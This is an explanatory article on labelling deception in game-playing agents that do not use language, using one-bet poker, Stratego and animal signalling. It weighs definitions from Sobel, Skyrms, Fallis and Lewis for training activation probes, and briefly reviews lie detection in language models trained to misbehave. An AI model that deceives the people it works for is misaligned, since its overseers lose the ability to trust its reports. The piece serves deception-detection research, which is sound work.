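# Labelling deception in game-playing agents that do not use language

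## Hidden information, strategies and probes

Labelling deception in game-playing agents means deciding, for each move, whether it was deceptive, or how deceptive it was. The agents play games such as poker, hide-and-seek and the board wargame Stratego, and do not use language. A poker program might bet on a weak hand, or a Stratego program might advance a weak piece as if it were strong. People readily call such moves deceptive, but the moves contain no statement that anyone could check for truth. With good labels, researchers could train a probe to look for deception inside an agent's neural network as well as in its play. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute between input and output.

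Labelling deception in language models can start from a common definition, adopted by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) in *Did you lie?*, that a model lies when it says something false while believing it to be false. A labeller must then check whether the statement is false and whether the model represents it as false. Checking belief takes more work. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt and discarded the questions where its answers disagreed with the facts. They then counted a reply in another role as a lie if it contradicted the model's normal answer.

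Even so, the labels can be wrong. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to misbehave, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs their supposed lies contradicted. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field still lacks examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

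A game-playing network provides less information for labelling deception. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game in which two armies spread over a grid and each tries to capture the other's base. Each player sees its own cells and the ones bordering them, plus a scoreboard with both sides' total land and army. On each action, a player sends units from one cell to a neighbouring cell or passes. The agent receives a reward only when the game ends, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Straka and colleagues write that the rules naturally give rise to feints toward one flank that mask an attack elsewhere, but nothing in the training marks any particular move as a feint.

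A record of a game played without language contains no false statements to look for. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false, so a message with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie. A move such as marching an army west has no accepted meaning, so it can't be a lie. Sobel's definition of deception depends on what the audience comes to believe, and it covers actions as well as statements. It can therefore apply to agents that never speak, though applying it takes some game theory.

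### Games with hidden information

A game has hidden information (or "imperfect information") when some players may know things that others do not. Chess and Go have none. Both players see the whole board, and the right move is the one that leads to the most valuable position. When information is hidden, the value of a decision depends partly on what the player would have done if its hidden information had been different, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, which introduces a superhuman Stratego program called Ataraxos. For example, a large bet frightens an opponent only if the player would also have bet with strong cards. The amount of hidden information ranges from 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em to more than 10^33 arrangements of pieces in Stratego.

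A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into probabilities over actions. The simplest setting in which policies and hidden facts interact is a signalling game, which *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes as a game between one informed and one uninformed player. The informed player knows some fact, such as its own card, and acts. The uninformed player sees the action but not the fact, and responds.

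What should the uninformed player now believe? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Write P(θ) for the probability of the hidden fact θ before any action, and σ(m | θ) for the probability that the informed player's policy gives to action m when θ is the case. After seeing m, the observer's belief in θ should be

μ(θ | m) = σ(m | θ) P(θ) / Σ σ(m | θ′) P(θ′),

where the sum runs over every possible hidden fact θ′. The top line is how often the fact and the action occur together, and the bottom line is how often the action occurs at all. (If the policy never produces the action, the bottom line is zero and the rule gives no answer, which causes some trouble for definitions built on it.) This updated probability is the observer's posterior, or simply its belief.

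If a player acts differently for every hidden fact, an observer can infer the fact from the action. Game theorists call this separating play. In pooling, the player acts the same way whatever the hidden fact is, so the observer keeps its original belief. Bluffing in poker mostly falls between the two. The player bets some weak hands as if they were strong but not others, so a bet gives the observer some information but leaves real doubt.

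An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The idea goes back to *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), which presents a theory of players who act independently, without collaborating or communicating. In games with hidden information, an equilibrium often requires a mixed strategy, a policy that chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. If a poker player bets only with good cards, opponents soon learn to fold, so the player needs to bluff sometimes, but not so often that opponents always call. Sokota and colleagues note that strong play in Stratego, a much larger game, also needs substantial randomisation, enough that competent players beat top players more often than they would in chess.

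In equilibrium, the observer derives its beliefs from the other player's actual policy using Bayes' rule. It is therefore right about how often the other player bluffs, and is uncertain only about which hand that player currently holds.

### Probes and the labels they need

In its usual form a probe is a logistic regression on activations. Record the network's activations at some layer as a list of numbers g. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results together with a constant k, and squeezes the total into a probability:

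p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·g + k)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant so that p is high for examples labelled "deceptive" and low for examples labelled "not deceptive". The researcher then tests the probe on examples held back from training. If it predicts their labels well, the activations contain information that correlates with the label and that a weighted sum can extract.

Training a probe requires labelled examples, each of which pairs what the probe receives with the true value of what it should predict (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). For lie detection in four language models, Goyal, Cen and Ho varied the supply of examples from 100 to 3,000 queries per model. The choice of examples also affects what the probe measures. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier linear probes, which differed mainly in their training data,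 and found that many tracked things that were merely correlated with truth in that data, such as whether a reply followed instructions.

Probes also work on networks that don't use language, provided the labels exist. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets on a small grid, plans ahead. For every square, they recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or "never" if it would not do so again. They took these labels from recordings of finished episodes. They then fitted probes with as few as 160 parameters to the network's activations, using 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for testing. They also fitted comparison probes to the raw board, in case a probe could work out the answer without the network. The probes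 on activations did far better.

A recording of a poker hand contains the cards, the bet and the result, but labelling the bet deceptive requires a definition of deception. One way around this problem is to ask people. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) addresses a similar problem in Go, where no ground truth exists for which concepts matter in a given position. The study took some of its labels from human comments on 10,000 games and others from programs that search the board for known patterns. Comments are useful, but a commentator who writes "nice bluff" is reporting an impression and may be reacting to the outcome.

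Games have one large advantage over conversation, which is that the simulator holds every hidden fact. Ataraxos includes a network trained to predict the opponent's concealed pieces, which was possible because the true pieces are available in self-play, where the program plays against itself. A researcher can also query an agent's policy for the probability it gives to each action, including with cards the agent did not hold. From those probabilities, the researcher can use Bayes' rule to calculate what an observer who knew the policy would believe, whereas researchers studying a language model have to infer beliefs from answers.

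### The one-bet game

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* places poker squarely within the general theory of games. Poker had long been considered partly a matter of psychology, and Kuhn observed that people thought bluffing in particular put it beyond the reach of mathematics. Real poker was too complex to solve completely, so Kuhn studied a tiny version.

The one-bet game is even smaller and starts with 2 chips in the pot. Player 1 holds an ace or a queen with equal chance, and player 2 always holds a king, so the ace wins and the queen loses if the players compare cards. Only player 1 knows which card it holds. Player 1 either checks, in which case they compare cards at once, or bets 2 chips. After a bet, player 2 either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by putting in 2 chips, after which they compare cards. The game is a special case of Basic Endgame, a model of the last round of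 betting between two players that Ferguson and Ferguson describe in *The Endgame in Poker*.

The payoffs below count chips from this point on. The 2 chips already in the pot belong to nobody yet, so each row adds up to 2.

| Card and play | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ace, check | +2 | 0 |
| Ace, bet, fold | +2 | 0 |
| Ace, bet, call | +4 | −2 |
| Queen, check | 0 | +2 |
| Queen, bet, fold | +2 | 0 |
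| Queen, bet, call | −2 | +4 |

An ace should always bet, since a bet earns at least the 2 chips that a check would and sometimes earns 4.

The queen is harder. Let c be the chance that player 2 calls. A queen that bets wins 2 chips when player 2 folds and loses 2 when player 2 calls, so it earns an average of 2(1 − c) − 2c = 2 − 4c, compared with 0 for a check. If c is below 1/2, player 1 should bet every queen. Half of all bets then come from queens, so a call earns player 2 an average of ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1 chip, and player 2 should always call. If c is above 1/2, player 1 should never bet a queen. Every bet then means an ace, and player 2 should always fold. Each case contradicts its own assumption about c, so c must be 1/2.

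Player 2 will only mix calls and folds if both earn the same. Folding earns 0. If q is the chance that a bet comes from a queen, calling earns 4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2, and this equals 0 when q = 1/3. Now let x be the chance that player 1 bets a queen. By Bayes' rule,

q = (½ × x) / (½ × x + ½ × 1) = x / (1 + x),

and q = 1/3 requires x = 1/2. In equilibrium, then, the ace always bets, the queen bets half the time, and player 2 calls half the time.

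In a typical run of four hands, player 1 bets with two aces and one queen, and checks with the other queen. One bet in three is made with a queen, so after a bet player 2 should put the chance of a queen at 1/3. After a check the chance is 1, because player 1 checks only with a queen.

The general solution in Ferguson and Ferguson gives the same numbers. If each player antes a, the bet is b and the probability of the winning card is P, the weak hand bluffs with probability (b/(2a + b)) × (P/(1 − P)) and player 2 folds with probability b/(2a + b). Both probabilities are 1/2 when a = 1, b = 2 and P = 1/2. (They count the ante as a loss, so the queen earns −1 in their version and 0 in the table.) The weak hand bluffs less often when the bet is smaller. Hawrilenko's *Game Theory for Humans*, a set of MIT lecture slides, works through the same game with a coin instead of cards and a bet half the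 size of the pot. In that version, the weak side bluffs a third of the time and the opponent calls two-thirds of bets.

If player 2 calls half the time, player 1 earns an average of 2 − 4 × ½ = 0 chips by betting with the queen, the same as by checking. With the ace, player 1 earns an average of 3 chips because player 2 calls half of the bets, so the average over both cards is 1.5 chips. If player 1 never bluffed, player 2 would fold to every bet and the average would drop to 1. It would also be 1 if player 1 bluffed with every queen, since player 2 would then always call. This is a small example of the dependence that Sokota and colleagues describe, because betting with the queen benefits player 1 only by increasing the winnings from the ace.

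### What a label could record

A label for a decision, such as a bet with the queen, might record what the opponent came to believe. Before the bet, player 2 assigned a probability of 1/2 to player 1 holding the queen. Afterwards it assigned 1/3, which is further from the truth. If player 1 had checked, the probability would have been 1, so by this measure the bet had a large effect.

A label might instead record what the players gained or lost. By betting, player 1 gains 2 chips if player 2 folds and loses 2 chips if player 2 calls. On average over the two responses, player 1 neither gains nor loses, and player 2 collects the same 2 chips it would have collected after a check. The bet therefore changes beliefs considerably but doesn't change average payoffs.

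A bet on a weak card can also win the pot without changing the opponent's beliefs. If the deck is changed so that player 1 holds an ace three times out of four, then in Ferguson and Ferguson's solution player 1 bets every hand and player 2 always folds. Player 2 believes there is a 1/4 chance that player 1 holds the queen, both before and after the bet, yet player 1 wins the pot even with the queen. Sobel distinguishes "deception", the effect on beliefs, from "damage", the harm to the receiver's decisions. He uses "bluff" more narrowly than in everyday speech, for deception that benefits the sender.

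A label might also record the agent's aim. Smith and colleagues use a poker bluff as their example of tactical deception, in which someone acts because of the effect on another's state of mind and would act differently if they expected a different reaction. They contrast it with a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden. A network trained only on wins and losses could resemble either. Two networks might each bet with exactly half their queens, and so produce the same beliefs in player 2 and the same payoffs on every hand. Yet only one might compute anything about how player 2 will respond.

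## Deception as a change in the opponent's beliefs

To label an action by its effect on beliefs, a researcher needs to know the truth and what the opponent believes after the action. Both are available in the one-bet game, where player 2 responds to a bet by assigning a probability of 1/3 to the queen and 2/3 to the ace.

Turning these numbers into a label requires a rule for which beliefs count as deceived. Sobel rejects two possible rules, one too broad and one too narrow. The first counts an action as deceptive whenever it leaves the opponent less than certain of the truth, a state that Sobel calls "inaccurate" belief. Under this rule, a bet with the ace would be deceptive because player 2 still suspects a queen, although nobody would call that bet a bluff. The second rule requires a deceptive action to convince the opponent that the truth is impossible. Even a bet with the queen would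 then count as honest, because an opponent who knows that player 1 sometimes bluffs never rules out the queen.

The alternative is to compare the opponent's belief with a baseline belief. The two main candidates for the baseline are what the opponent believed before the action and what it would have believed after a different action.

### The belief before the action

An observer's belief before it sees the action is its prior. With the prior as baseline, an action m misleads about the true fact θ if it makes the truth look less likely than before:

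μ(θ | m) < P(θ).

Betting with the queen passes this test because it lowers the probability the opponent assigns to the queen from 1/2 to 1/3. Betting with the ace and checking with the queen both raise the probability the opponent assigns to the card player 1 holds, so betting with the queen is the only one of player 1's three equilibrium actions that misleads.

The label can also be a number. The simplest is the drop in the probability player 2 gives to the truth, here 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, suggests measuring how far a signal's content is from the truth by −log₂ of the probability it gives to the actual state. By that measure, player 2 starts 1 bit from the truth and ends about 1.58 bits from it, so the bet misleads by about 0.58 bits. The choice of measure affects which examples dominate a training set. A bluff that cuts the probability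 of the truth from 1/2 to 1/100 scores about three times as high as the queen's bet when measured by the drop in probability, but nearly ten times as high in bits.

If the observer uses Bayes' rule and knows the policy, its beliefs after each action, weighted by how often the agent takes that action, must average to the prior. Player 1 bets three hands in four, which lowers the observer's probability of a queen to ⅓, and checks one in four, which raises it to 1. The average is ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½, which is the prior. An agent therefore can't mislead such an observer about the same fact with every action it might take. If its bets make the queen look less likely, its checks must make it look more likely.

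### The belief after another action

Sobel's own definition uses the other baseline. In full, a message m is deceptive, given the true state θ and the observer's beliefs μ, if there is a message n with μ(θ | n) > 0, a number p that is at least 0 and less than 1, and a probability distribution ρ with ρ(θ) = 0, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ.

The dots mean that the equation holds for every hidden state. The belief that m induces is a mixture of the belief that n would have induced and ρ, which is wholly false because it gives the true state no probability. Both m and n can be moves in a game.

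For the queen's bet, let n be the check, and write each belief as a pair, with the probability of the queen before that of the ace. The belief after the bet is (1/3, 2/3), the belief after a check is (1, 0), and the wholly false belief is (0, 1). Then

(1/3, 2/3) = ⅓ × (1, 0) + ⅔ × (0, 1),

so the definition holds with p = 1/3. The ace's bet fails the test. Its only alternative is a check, after which player 2 would consider the ace impossible, and the condition μ(θ | n) > 0 excludes alternatives of that kind. Sobel includes the condition because an agent that has no way of making the truth seem possible isn't responsible for the observer's error.

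The table gives the probability that player 2 assigns to the card player 1 really holds.

| Card and action | Before the action | After it | After the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace, bet | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Queen, bet | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Queen, check | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

Sobel also defines a stricter category. A message m is strongly deceptive if some n induces a different belief that lies on the straight line from m's belief to certainty of the truth:

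μ(· | n) = p μ(· | m) + (1 − p) I(· | θ),

where I puts all its probability on θ and p is again at least 0 and less than 1. With two hidden states the two definitions coincide, and both amount to asking whether some other action would have given the truth a higher probability. With three or more states, strong deception is unusual, because three beliefs seldom lie on one line.

Both baselines give the queen's bet the same label because of the averaging rule. If there are only two actions and the policy uses both, a bet can lower the probability the opponent assigns to the truth below the prior only if a check would have raised it above the prior, so the yes-or-no labels must match. The size of the drop still depends on the baseline. The bet leaves the probability 1/6 below the prior and 2/3 below its value after a check.

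The two standards can disagree when there is a third action. Suppose player 1 can also make a small bet. With an ace, it makes the large bet 60% of the time and the small bet 40% of the time. With a queen, it makes the small bet 60% of the time and otherwise checks. (This policy is for illustration and is not an equilibrium.) After a small bet, player 2 gives the queen a probability of 0.6. A small bet with a queen therefore brings player 2 closer to the truth, so it does not mislead by the standard of the prior. Under Sobel's definition it is deceptive with p = 0.6, because a check would have revealed the queen. Sobel notes the same disagreement in disclosure, where telling part of the truth improves on the prior but is deceptive when full disclosure is possible.

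This makes large games awkward to label. With two hidden states, Sobel's definition counts every action as deceptive except the one that does most to reveal the truth, or any that tie with it. When an agent has dozens of legal moves, some odd move will often reveal the hidden state, so nearly all the others are labelled deceptive. A probe can't learn much from a class that contains almost every move. Sobel acknowledges that the definition may permit "too much" deception. A labeller could instead record the size of the gap, or compare each move only with moves the agent was reasonably likely to make, but that requires choosing another threshold.

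### When the agent bets every hand

The other-action baseline also has a problem when an action never occurs. If an agent bets with both cards, player 2 learns nothing from a bet, so player 2's belief stays at 1/2 and no bet is misleading relative to the prior.

Sobel's definition requires player 2's belief after a check, but Bayes' rule does not determine that belief because this agent never checks. Let r be the probability player 2 would assign to the queen after a check. Betting a queen is deceptive if r is above 1/2, betting an ace is deceptive if r is below 1/2, and neither is deceptive if r is exactly 1/2. For example, if player 2 would read a check as weakness, r is 1 and betting a queen is deceptive with p = 1/2. If player 2 would suspect a trap, r is 0 and betting an ace is deceptive. Observing player 2 does not reveal r either, because a check ends the hand at once and player 2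 never acts on that belief.

A trained network rarely gives any legal action a probability of exactly zero, so a researcher could calculate r from the small probabilities that remain. If the network checks 0.3% of its queens and 0.1% of its aces, r is 3/4 and every bet with a queen is deceptive. If the two percentages swap, r falls to 1/4 and every bet with an ace is deceptive. The label on almost every hand would then depend on a tiny difference in how often the agent checks each card, when it almost never checks either. A strict yes-or-no label based on the prior would flip as well, but measuring the change from the prior would show that the bet moves player 2's belief by only about 0.0005.

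Betting every hand can also be good play. With the altered deck, player 1 gets an ace three times out of four and player 2 always folds. Player 1 then earns 2 chips with an ace whether they bet or check, but gives up 2 chips by checking a queen. A thoughtful observer might therefore take an unexpected check as a sign of an ace. Under Sobel's definition, betting an ace would then be deceptive and betting a queen would not, the reverse of what a poker player would say.

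Sobel describes other pooling equilibria in which the label depends on what the observer would have believed after an unused message. If the observer would believe the same thing whatever the agent did, no action is deceptive. Sobel regards this as essential to any notion of deception, because an agent cannot deceive an observer who ignores it.

### Is failing to inform the same as misleading?

Sobel gives two reasons for rejecting the prior as the baseline. First, an action could count as deceptive even though it had no influence on beliefs. Second, an agent might have no way to avoid deceiving. Suppose that before the hand begins, player 2 thinks there is a 50% chance that player 1 will hold a queen, but lowers this to 30% as soon as player 1 acts, whatever the action. It would be strange to blame the action for this change, but if player 1 does hold a queen, every available action would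 count as deceptive because player 2 ends up giving the truth a lower probability.

Neither problem can arise if the observer applies Bayes' rule to the agent's real policy. The observer's beliefs then average out to the prior, so at least one available action leaves the truth no less likely than before. If the beliefs don't depend on the action, they must stay at the prior. Sobel himself says that unavoidable deception requires behaviour out of equilibrium. The objections therefore matter little for a label calculated from the policy, but more for one that uses the beliefs of a person or a trained model of the opponent.

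If some message represents silence and leaves the prior unchanged, Sobel's definition allows the prior to be treated as the belief that silence would induce. But Sobel warns that silence usually changes beliefs too. In the one-bet game, the closest action to silence is a check, which fully reveals player 1's private information to player 2.

The main objection to the other-action baseline predates Sobel's paper. In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, Fallis (2015) argues that a signal that leaves the receiver less well informed than it could have been does not thereby mislead it. On that view, the small bet with the queen is not misleading, because it gave player 2 true information and player 1 merely declined to give more. Fallis allows that keeping someone from a truth can count as deception in an important wider sense, which comes from work by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas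 Feehan.

The disagreement seems to be partly about what "deception" means. A researcher can measure and record separately whether an action moved the opponent's beliefs away from the truth and whether it kept them further from the truth than necessary. The equilibrium bluff with a queen does both. A probe trained on a single label for both would learn some mixture of misleading and withholding.

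### Skyrms's condition and its critics

Fallis was responding to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose book *Signals* (2010) covers signalling by creatures as simple as bacteria. Skyrms needed a definition that did not mention intentions or even minds, which makes it a natural candidate for neural networks. As Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, set it out, a signal carries misleading information if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. (Skyrms's full definition of deception adds conditions on who gains and who loses.)

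With two hidden states, the halves of this condition are equivalent, since the probability of the ace rises exactly when that of the queen falls. With three states, one half can hold without the other. Fallis and Lewis illustrate this with a sender-receiver game from Skyrms, which they recast as a story about animals looking for a place to mate. A female is equally likely to live on land, in water or both. She signals, and the male, who can't tell which type she is, picks the meeting place. Each cell of the table gives her payoff and then his.

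| Female | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that land and amphibious females both send signal A, and aquatic females send signal B. After signal A, the male's belief moves from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). His best choice is then the beach, which has a payoff of 8, compared with an average of 5 for land or water. If the female is amphibious, signal A has raised his probability for the false proposition that she lives on land from 1/3 to 1/2, so it is misleading by Skyrms's condition. Skyrms used a game of this kind to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible.

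Fallis and Lewis reply with a shell game. A performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. Your belief moves from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as the male's did. You have ruled out a falsehood and nobody has misled you, even though one of the wrong cups now looks more likely. They also show that, under Skyrms's condition, a change of belief and its reverse can both count as misleading. If the first state is true, moving from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) raises the probability of the second state, and moving back raises the probability of the third.

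These arguments are persuasive and matter for games with many hidden states. Any action that rules out some of the hands an opponent thinks a player might hold will raise the probability of others, usually including hands the player does not hold. Almost every informative move would therefore be misleading under Skyrms's condition.

Godfrey-Smith had made a similar objection, writing that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". The female who sends signal A in effect signals that she is land or amphibious, which is true. He proposed a different test, based on what keeps a signal in use. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls when they see predators, and sometimes give a false one to keep a rival away. Honest calls keep the monkeys listening, but false calls would make them stop if they became common. Godfrey-Smith calls such false uses "non-maintaining" and counts them as deceptive.

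Fallis and Lewis test this by calculating whether the receiver would do better with a different response if the agent were more likely to send the signal in a given state. The queen's bet is non-maintaining by this test, because if player 1 bets queens more than half the time, player 2 does better by always calling than by calling half the time.

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, brings in the population of senders. The receiver knows how senders behave on average but not how this one behaves. In Fallis and Lewis's statement of the condition, an agent misuses a signal m in state θ if

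P(θ | m from this agent) > P(θ | m from the population),

and if, for some false state, the inequality runs the other way. Deception also requires a benefit to the sender. Suppose most players bet half their queens, but one player bets them all. A bet from that player means a queen half the time, while player 2, going by the average, puts it at 1/3. This is misuse. The ordinary player's bluff is not, because it is part of the average. In self-play, where every opponent is a copy of the same network, no agent departs from the population and nothing would receive the label.

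Fallis and Lewis test both proposals on the mating game with a different signalling policy. Land females send signal A with probability 7/9 and signal B with probability 2/9. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send a third signal. After signal A, the male's belief is (7/9, 2/9, 0), and the beach is still his best choice.

When an amphibious female sends signal A, the probability that the male assigns to the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The signal therefore seems misleading, though it also rules out one falsehood. Fallis and Lewis settle whether it misleads by comparing the male's new belief with (2/3, 1/3, 0). That belief gives the truth the same probability as his original belief, but it is no more accurate overall because it puts all the remaining probability on one falsehood. The male's new belief is even less accurate because it gives the truth only 2/9.

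Yet the signal is a maintaining use, because the beach would remain the male's best choice even if every amphibious female sent signal A. It is also not misuse if all females follow the policy. They argue that both tests therefore miss a clear case of deception. Both can also label a signal deceptive when it is not. An amphibious female who sends signal B raises the male's belief in the truth to 7/9, but her signal is a non-maintaining use because he would switch to the water if amphibious females sent it more than 8/9 of the time. For misuse, they imagine a population whose signal moves the receiver's beliefs to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and one sender who uses it only in the first two states. When the first state is true, that sender misuses the signal but brings the receiver closer to the truth.

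These counterexamples work only if deception requires misleading someone, and in Fallis's wider sense it does not. Sobel's definition happens to agree with Fallis and Lewis about both signalling policies. Under the first policy, signal A from the amphibious female is not deceptive, because the only other signal in use would make the male think her type impossible. Under the second, it is deceptive with p = 2/7, because signal B would have given him more accurate beliefs about her type.

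Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's general approach, but count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Predatory *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flash of another species and eat the males that respond. Once males have adjusted to this, a flash rules out the possibility that nobody is there, and raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator in the same proportion. The male's probabilities are more accurate than before, so Fallis and Lewis accept the uncomfortable result that the predator has not misled him. Under Sobel's baseline, the predator would count as misleading him, as we would ordinarily say, if it had some other flash that would give it away.

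In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez criticises judging signals one at a time. Some signalling arrangements serve the sender's and receiver's interests equally but still contain signals that are deceptive by Skyrms's account. The objection is weaker in two-player poker, where the players divide a fixed pot and so have no mutually beneficial arrangement to protect, but it could matter more among teammates.

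### Three or more possible hands

Requiring an action to make beliefs "less accurate" works only if there is an agreed measure of accuracy. The choice of measure matters little with two hidden states, because lowering the probability of the true state must raise the probability of the other. With three states, the same action can make beliefs more accurate by one common measure and less accurate by another.

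Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, compare three standard rules. Write b(θ) for the probability given to the truth and b(j) for the probability given to any state j. The inaccuracy of the belief is:

- Brier rule: (1 − b(θ))² + the sum of b(j)² over the false states
- Logarithmic rule: −ln b(θ)
- Spherical rule: 1 − b(θ) / √(the sum of b(j)² over all states)

They disagree in a version of the one-bet game where player 1 draws from three aces, three queens and one jack. Player 2 still holds a king, which beats the queens and the jack. Player 1's strategy is to bet with an ace or the jack and check with a queen. When player 1 draws the jack and bets, player 2's probabilities for jack, queen and ace change from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 0, 3/4).

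| Rule | Inaccuracy before the bet | Inaccuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Logarithmic | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| Spherical | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The bet counts as misleading under the Brier rule but as informative under the other two. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability that player 2 gives the jack, which has risen. The Brier rule also penalises beliefs that concentrate on a single wrong card, and player 2 now gives the ace a probability of 3/4.

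Lewis and Fallis use the same probabilities for three murder suspects, and conclude that the Brier rule is at fault. A detective who eliminates one innocent suspect, and learns nothing about the other two, has surely made progress. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that such cases are common in the history of science. One of their examples is the Michelson–Morley experiment, which ruled out a stationary ether when most physicists still gave little credence to the truth that there is no ether. With plausible starting probabilities of 0.04 for no ether and 0.48 for each of two ether theories, the Brier score worsens from 1.38 to 1.69. They also find that, with three hypotheses, the starting beliefs for which ruling out a false hypothesis worsens the score fill a large, continuous region.

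Defenders of the rule can reply that an even spread over the falsehoods has some value. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* adds that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others, and recommends weighting scoring rules to reflect this. Sobel suggests something similar for states with a natural order or distance between them. In Stratego, for example, mistaking a captain for a major is a smaller error than mistaking it for a marshal.

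The card game gives some support to this reply. A queen and a jack both lose to player 2's king, so for player 2's decision the queen was nearly the right answer. Ruling it out counts as progress only if the aim is to name player 1's exact card. If the question is simply whether the king wins, the true answer is yes, and the bet cuts the probability of that answer from 4/7 to 1/4, so the bet is misleading by every measure.

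A labeller therefore has to choose which hidden fact the label is about, as well as which baseline to use. If the opponent can only call or fold, the natural choice is whether the opponent's hand wins. In a longer game, where a player might play a queen differently from a jack in later rounds, the exact card could matter too. The same bet would then make the opponent's belief about one fact more accurate and its belief about the other less accurate.

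## Whether a bluff that everyone expects can deceive

In equilibrium, player 2 in the one-bet game knows that player 1 bets half its queens. This leads to an objection to calling any of those bets deceptive:

1. In equilibrium, player 2 knows player 1's policy, including how often player 1 bluffs.
2. Player 2 applies Bayes' rule to that policy, so its belief after a bet is exactly the one the evidence supports.
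3. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, and a belief that the evidence supports isn't false.
4. An equilibrium bluff therefore deceives nobody.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a sender who knows something that a receiver does not and gains by exaggerating it. They define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them, and call such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, agree that nobody can deceive a fully rational player in equilibrium, because that player understands the opponent's strategy perfectly.

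### Right on average, wrong on the hand

Player 2's beliefs are as good as the objection requires. After a bet, player 2 puts the chance of a queen at 1/3, and a third of all bets do come from queens. Seeing player 1's action also improves player 2's beliefs on average. Over many hands, the probability player 2 gives to player 1's actual card averages 2/3 after the action, compared with 1/2 before.

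When player 1 bets a queen, however, that probability drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Sobel makes the same point about a sender who exaggerates. A rational receiver is right "on average", but in some states the message leads it to a worse decision. The receiver knows this will happen and can prevent it only by ignoring the sender.

The dispute is therefore about what makes a belief false. As Sobel reads Kartik and colleagues, a belief is false only if it conflicts with the prior and the equilibrium policies. Sobel counts a belief as false if another available action would have brought it closer to the truth. *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) calls this approach "interim, not ex ante", meaning that it judges an action once the hidden fact is settled, not on average beforehand. A labeller also judges actions this way, because each label applies to one decision made with one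 particular card.

In equilibrium, separating play cannot deceive, because it leaves the observer certain of the truth. But Sobel finds that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, mixed strategies are typically deceptive when an informed player acts and the other player sees the action.

A bet changes player 2's beliefs because player 1 risks 2 chips by betting with a queen. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, explains why free messages fail when the players' interests are opposed. If a message carried information, the receiver would use it to gain at the sender's expense, so the sender would do better to make it uninformative. If player 1 merely announced "I have an ace", the announcement would therefore change nothing in equilibrium.

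Player 2 could avoid deception by ignoring bets. It would then keep its original belief of 1/2 and call every time, because calling looks profitable at that belief. Player 1's best response would be to bet only aces, and player 2's average payoff would fall from 0.5 chips a hand to 0. Sobel notes more generally that a receiver who can be deceived may also benefit from communication.

### Mimics

Biologists have the same problem with mimicry, such as when predatory fireflies copy another species' mating flash. In an example from the blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, a patch of forest contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. When predators first copy the flash, males still take it to mean a mate, so the probability they give to a predator falls from 1/6 to 0, which is misleading by any standard. Once males have adapted, a flash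 raises their probability of a mate to 2/3 and of a predator to 1/3. If a predator sent the flash, the male's beliefs have moved closer to the truth, though he may still be eaten.

Fallis and Lewis have since dropped their view that such a predator does not mislead the adapted male. Their *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) offers a new account of what a signal means, under which the predator does mislead and deceive.

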